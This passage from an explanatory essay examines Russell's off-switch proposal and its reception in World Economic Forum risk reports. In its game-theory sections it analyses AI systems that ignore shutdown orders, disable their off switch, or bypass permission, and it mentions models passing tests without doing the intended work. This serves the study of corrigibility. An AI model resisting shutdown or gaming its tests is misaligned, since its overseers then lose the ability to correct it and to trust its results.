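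*The Off-Switch Game* applies the same idea to shutdown. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. Suppose the robot's estimate is that an action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10, and that the person knows which is true. The average values are:

Acting at once = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switching off = 0

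Letting the person decide = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by letting the person decide whether to switch it off. The advantage of 4 over acting at once comes entirely from cases in which the person stops a harmful action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring is strictly better than either alternative if the person is rational and the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

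Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*, which is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. The paper's example of when deferring is a mistake is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. A robot certain that the action is good expects 10 whether it acts or defers to a person who never errs, so it gains nothing by deferring, and it does worse if the person can err.

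Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot creates the most value when its uncertainty about what people want matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty would make the robot defer more readily, but designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't choose useful actions to propose.

### Objections to the proposal

Russell concedes in his box that people are "irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, computationally limited and heterogeneous". Random mistakes are the easiest of these problems to handle. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of human error, but assumes the robot knows the pattern. Someone who lights a cigarette every morning may enjoy smoking or may be failing to quit, and the robot would see the same behaviour in both cases.

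Even perfectly rational behaviour can be ambiguous. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what a machine can infer when one action suits two different goals. For example, a machine might start with even odds that a person wants only tea or is equally happy with tea or coffee. Seeing the person make tea once can raise its probability for "only tea" to two-thirds, but no higher. In this case, the machine could learn more by making further observations or asking the person.

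Russell's proposal is harder to apply when people disagree. The off-switch game has one human player, but an action worth +10 to one person may be worth −12 to another. A machine that is uncertain about human preferences still needs a rule for whose switch to obey and how to weigh one person's interests against another's. Somebody has to make that political choice, and Russell does not specify who in his box.

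Ryan Carey raised a different objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017): a machine may be incorrigible, or unwilling to let people correct or stop it, if its programmers have made a mistake. In his example, the machine is properly uncertain about which of two types of preference a person has, but there is a 10% chance that its formula for turning preferences into scores contains a sign error. A machine with the error scores a risky action at 2 for one type of person and 54 for the other, while a safe action scores 1, so it chooses the risky action whatever it learns about the person and ignores an order to shut down.

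For one of the two types, the true value of that action is −50. This outcome occurs in 5% of games and lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The most anyone can gain from a single game is 2, so no human strategy can make the average positive. If programmers force the machine to obey shutdown orders, the person can get 1 from a working machine and switch off a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But this works only if the machine can't avoid the situation in which someone could give the order.

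Carey's objection is convincing because people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed errors in the robot's model as a subject for future work. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system is faulty. He thinks it could be combined with value learning, so he objects to relying on uncertainty alone.

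Another objection is that deference fades as the machine learns. The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has called this the problem of "fully updated deference". The table continues the example above, with the same stakes of +10 and −10.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking someone who never errs | Asking is better if the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
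| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | No rate |

With these stakes, a machine should defer only to somebody less likely to be wrong than it is. A well-designed machine with good evidence for its confidence does need less correction, as a defender of the proposal can reply, but a machine that is confident because its model is faulty will behave the same way, and people may not be able to tell the two apart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also admit that their game makes the person the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might do better to disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself.

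Russell later helped to show that deference can fail even without errors or overconfidence. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper on which he is a co-author, study a person and an AI that each know something the other doesn't. A person wants to delete some files and knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the code for the job is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and the values of running the code are:

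| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks permission without saying which code it has, a rational person refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person therefore benefits even though the AI bypasses the off switch in half the cases. If the AI could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision and average 2.

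Full communication between the person and the AI solves the problem here, but it may be impossible when the AI knows far more than it can explain. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can make the AI defer less often.

### How far present training follows the proposal

Developers have adopted part of Russell's idea. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then adjusts the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will like, without having to write down everything that makes an answer good.

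The difference is in how uncertainty is handled. The second model usually gives each answer a single score, and training treats that score as the objective, including any mistakes in it. A chatbot may ask a useful question or accept an instruction to stop because training rewarded that behaviour, but nothing guarantees that it has the incentive Russell's mathematics would provide. Garber and colleagues cite an argument by Rohin Shah and others that assistance games, which include CIRL, are better because they combine learning what a person wants and acting on it in a single strategy.

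Reasoning models are further from the proposal in one respect, because developers train them partly on mathematics and programming tasks, rewarding correct answers or code that passes its tests. This is the fixed objective that Russell warned about, and a model can sometimes satisfy a test without doing the intended work. To control their models, companies rely heavily on outside barriers and monitoring, such as those OpenAI strengthened after its failures in 2026. This approach is closer to Carey's separate safeguard than to a machine that defers because it is uncertain.

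Russell hoped that ordinary products would create commercial pressure for better methods. He pointed out that nobody would want an assistant that books employees into US$20,000-a-night suites or a robot that cooks the cat for dinner. This pressure works best on mistakes that customers can see. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The system had learned from human behaviour, but users' approval of an answer was a poor measure of whether it helped them.

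## Reception and the place of AI in later Global Risks Reports

Stuart Russell's proposal seems to have received almost no press coverage in 2017. Journalists who wrote about AI in that year's Global Risks Report relied mainly on the survey and on the Forum's press release, which contains nothing about value alignment or superintelligence.

The World Economic Forum's press release, *Under-Employed, Under-Inclusive and Under Threat* (2017), opens with inequality, polarization and environmental damage. AI appears under the last of three main findings, that society isn't keeping pace with technological change, which the release supports with the survey's comparison of twelve technologies. Executives of the two sponsors supplied the quotations about technology. Cecilia Reyes of Zurich Insurance warned that technology could eliminate jobs faster than it created them, and John Drzik of Marsh said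 that relying more on AI would worsen existing risks "such as cyber". The business coverage that followed was mostly about jobs and cyberattacks.

### What journalists selected

City A.M., a London business newspaper, led with the survey in *Artificial intelligence and robots are one of the biggest technological risks*. Drzik told its reporter about three dangers: more openings for cyberattacks, uncertainty about who is liable for a computer's decisions, and the effect on employment. The Forum's report attributes 86% of the manufacturing jobs the United States lost between 1997 and 2007 to rising productivity, but the article illustrates the effect on employment by saying that technology eliminated 86% of all the country's manufacturing jobs. The United States lost about a fifth of its manufacturing jobs in that period.

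Drzik told StrategicRISK, a magazine for corporate risk managers, that companies had to adopt AI because the benefits were too large to give up. But he argued that a clever developer gains by pursuing innovation rather than risk management, so society "cannot count on the entrepreneurs" to deal with shared risks. This argument for governing AI doesn't depend on superintelligence, and Davis and Philbeck could have used it in their chapter.

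The World Economic Forum's *Weaponized AI, digital espionage and other technology risks for 2017* mentions weaponized AI beyond its title in only part of one sentence, about rogue states and terrorists. The rest of the article is about hacking, data laws and jobs. Verdict, a business technology site, quoted a line about a new arms race in robotics and AI, but the line comes from a box on geopolitics in Part 1 of the report. Neither the Forum's article nor the line Verdict quoted draws on what Jean-Marc Rickli wrote about proportionality and deterrence.

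The business magazine The New Economy put the long-term danger in the headline of its article, *Artificial intelligence could pose an ‘existential threat’*. The article quotes the chapter's sentence about the "serious thinkers" who fear a superintelligence, but omits the chapter's qualification that the threat was still theoretical. It also wrongly reports that the Forum had identified AI as one of the world's most pressing risks. AI ranked first for potential harm only among the twelve new technologies, and the list of 30 global risks mentioned it only as an example within the entry on technological advances.

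That entry was not among the top ten risks for impact listed in Willige (2017), *You live in a world full of risks. These are the biggest*. Weapons of mass destruction came first and extreme weather second. The entry is also not among the nine risks Willige names from the ten that respondents thought most likely. Its exact position can only be read off a chart. The same respondents could therefore regard AI as the most dangerous new technology and still worry more about storms, migration and terrorism.

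Some writers said little about AI. Climate Central (2017) mentioned "the machines" in passing before turning to climate change. Erwann Michel-Kerjan, a member of the report's advisory board, wrote one sentence about AI in Scientific American's *The Future of Global Risk* (2017), and that sentence appears word for word in the press release. He also cautioned, as most of the coverage did not, that a survey of perceptions cannot precisely measure the risks themselves.

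The World Privacy Forum's *World Economic Forum Global Risk Report identifies cyberattacks and data theft* seems more likely to be based on a reading of the chapter. The privacy group, which is not connected to the World Economic Forum, quoted the passage on surveillance and called the appearance of AI in the report "notable in and of itself".

### Reprints, citations and the lack of criticism

A month after publication, Robotics Law Journal printed a shortened version of the chapter as *Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The editors kept Rickli's box and dropped Russell's. They also cut the passage on how an AGI might become a superintelligence and the discussion of why AI is hard to regulate. The shortened version repeated two of the chapter's factual problems, the wrong date for the open letter on AI research and the misleading 15% figure for DeepMind's energy savings.

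A draft white paper from October 2017 on the World Bank's website cites the chapter for its definition of narrow AI (World Bank, 2017). The draft repeats the definition almost word for word, including the confusing abbreviation ASI.

*Serious AI Challenges that Require Our Attention*, a July 2017 blog post from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, came closest to a challenge. It contrasts Elon Musk's fears with the findings of a Stanford University panel, which saw no sign that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and uses the Forum's survey to argue that AI still needed attention. Its main example is predictive policing, the use of algorithms to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them.

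The Stanford panel disagreed with Davis and Philbeck about priorities but did not really contradict their timeline. It considered the years up to 2030, and the earliest date Davis and Philbeck mention for AGI is the 2030s. Somebody can accept that superintelligence is decades away and still think, as they did, that people should prepare for it early.

Direct criticism of the chapter appears scarce. None of these writers disputed its arguments or corrected its errors, and those who used its text treated it as a convenient introduction to AI. A draft policy paper and a reprint are too little evidence of how often academics cited it.

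### Before the chapter

The World Economic Forum had already covered the dangers of advanced AI in the 2015 edition of its Global Risks Report, before the World Privacy Forum expressed surprise at finding AI in the 2017 report. The 2015 edition also covered synthetic biology and gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. It appeared in January 2015, the same month that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organization, published the open letter that Davis and Philbeck misdated. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge welcomed the edition and quoted it at length.

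The 2015 Global Risks Report said that some risks from new technologies could be existential, "that is, endangering the future of human life". It credited Russell with the view that the main problem is aligning an AI's goals with human goals. It also warned that if a machine smarter than people had slightly wrong goals, people might be no more able to stop it than chimpanzees are to stop humans.

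This short passage is better than the 2017 chapter in two respects. It describes advanced AI as unlikely to become "conscious and malicious", and so avoids the later confusion between awareness and ability. It also gives a source for its timeline, a survey in which the most-cited living AI scientists expected human-level AI in the second half of the century, if not sooner. Davis and Philbeck give no source for theirs.

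Official and business interest grew quickly in late 2016. In September, the Stanford panel reported, and Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to study good practice and inform the public. In October, a committee of British MPs called for a standing commission on AI. The White House published a report on the future of AI the same month, but advised that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in Cambridge that autumn.

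From 5 to 8 January 2017, the Future of Life Institute brought researchers, executives and philosophers together at Asilomar in California. They agreed on 23 principles, one of which calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. The Forum's chapter makes a similar argument but can't have drawn on the meeting. The Forum published the report three days after the meeting ended, and the report's reference number, 050117, suggests the file was ready on the day the meeting began.

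City A.M. also mentions a US$27 million fund for research on AI in the public interest. Its backers, who included the founders of LinkedIn and eBay, announced it the day before the Forum's report came out.

### AI in the later rankings

The year after the 2017 chapter, the World Economic Forum (2018) still classified AI under its broad entry for technological advances. By 2024, AI had its own entry, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies".

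| Edition | Entry that covers AI | Short-term rank | Ten-year rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adverse consequences of technological advances | Not asked | Outside the top ten for impact |
| 2024 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 29th over two years | 6th |
| 2026 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th for 2026 itself; 30th over two years | 5th |

The two ranks in the last row, 30th and 5th, come from a single survey, in which respondents rated the severity of each risk over the next two years and again over the next ten. They thought the harm from AI would be modest by 2028, compared with other risks, and among the worst by 2036. From the 2024 edition to the 2026 edition, AI fell only one place on the two-year list and rose only one place on the ten-year list.

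It is impossible to calculate how far AI has risen in the rankings since 2017. Respondents that year rated likelihood from 1 to 7 and impact from 1 to 5, both over ten years, while the later rankings use one severity score for each period. The 2017 entry that included AI also covered geoengineering and synthetic biology. Even the 2017 and 2018 results are hard to compare, because the Forum changed the likelihood scale from 1–7 to 1–5.

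AI's eighth place for 2026 comes from a different type of question. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) explains that each respondent picked a single top risk for the current year, and 4% picked AI. A minority who see AI as the top risk can therefore raise its rank on this question without much affecting its average severity rating. If the other 96% considered AI trivial, it could still come eighth as long as most of their votes went to a few other risks, but its average severity rating would be low.

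The Forum's editors suggest that AI ranked 30th because respondents may see its harm either as distant or as part of more immediate risks such as war and misinformation. The second reason seems stronger, because misinformation came second on the two-year list and AI makes convincing false images and recordings easy to produce. The 2017 entry was too broad to show how much people worried about AI, and some of that worry may now be counted under other risks.

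Respondents have stayed fairly hopeful about technology. In 2017 they rated the benefits of all twelve technologies above the harms. In the 2026 survey, 32% expected a calm or stable two years for technological risks, and 18% expected the same over ten years, the best long-term outlook of the five risk categories.

### From superintelligence to market power

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* suggests, in a section called "AI in charge", that AI's high rank among ten-year risks may reflect dangers that are "systemic or even existential", but most of the section is about who owns the technology, who benefits from it and how armies use it.

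They first discuss the supply chain for advanced AI, which a few companies and countries control. If banks and public services all rely on the same few models, one weakness could affect them all at once. They argue that a licensing system would improve oversight of the most powerful models but could also increase concentration by protecting established companies from competitors. The same objection applies to the certification agency proposed by Matthew Scherer, the lawyer Davis and Philbeck relied on, since a large company can afford certification more easily than a small one.

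The later report also discusses inequality between countries. Poorer countries may gain less from AI while being more exposed to misinformation and crime, and they may lack the specialists needed to regulate it. Countries that already lead will use AI to develop the next generation of technology, increasing their lead. The 2017 chapter mentions inequality only in connection with jobs.

The Global Risks Report 2024 fills the gap in Rickli's argument about first strikes by warning that AI could, in theory, target the nuclear weapons a country keeps for retaliation. It also describes how a war could start by mistake if an AI system interpreted a fighter jet flying near a border as an attack, when a human officer would recognize familiar posturing.

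Little of Russell's problem remains in the 2024 section. It mentions AGI and self-improving models but doesn't explain why a capable machine might pursue the wrong goal or resist correction. It links existential consequences most directly to the use of AI in nuclear weapons. According to the World Economic Forum, the 2026 edition returns to AI in a section called "AI at large", which covers labour markets, society and military uses.

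### Influence or record?

The 2017 chapter arguably helped to make AI risk respectable. The Forum's readers include ministers and chief executives, many of whom would never have read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The chapter calmly discussed the possibility of human extinction, in a report that also covered pensions and power grids and came from an organization that few people regard as eccentric. The World Privacy Forum's reaction is slight evidence that this mattered to someone.

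The timing suggests instead that the Forum recorded a change that others had made. Researchers had published their open letter two years earlier, governments and technology companies were already responding, and the Forum itself had published the central argument in 2015. The Forum opened a centre in San Francisco in March 2017 to work on governing new technologies, but it had announced the centre before anyone could have reacted to the chapter. If the chapter had greatly changed the Forum's thinking, the Forum would probably have given AI a separate entry in the 2018 report.

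The second reading is more convincing, although the chapter may still have had some influence. Readers who took the subject more seriously after January 2017 because of it would have had little reason to cite such a short chapter, so its influence would be hard to trace.

The later turning points also have clear causes outside the Forum. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people tried a capable AI system. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, declared in its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Russell signed it, as did the heads of three companies building the technology, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Davis and Philbeck had attributed the same fear to "some serious thinkers" in the 2017 report.

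That November, governments held a summit at Bletchley Park in England, where they commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. Its roughly 100 expert contributors treated loss of control as a risk on which specialists disagree, rather than as a fringe idea. The report gave governments a detailed review of the scientific evidence on AI risk, which a survey of business leaders and officials cannot provide.
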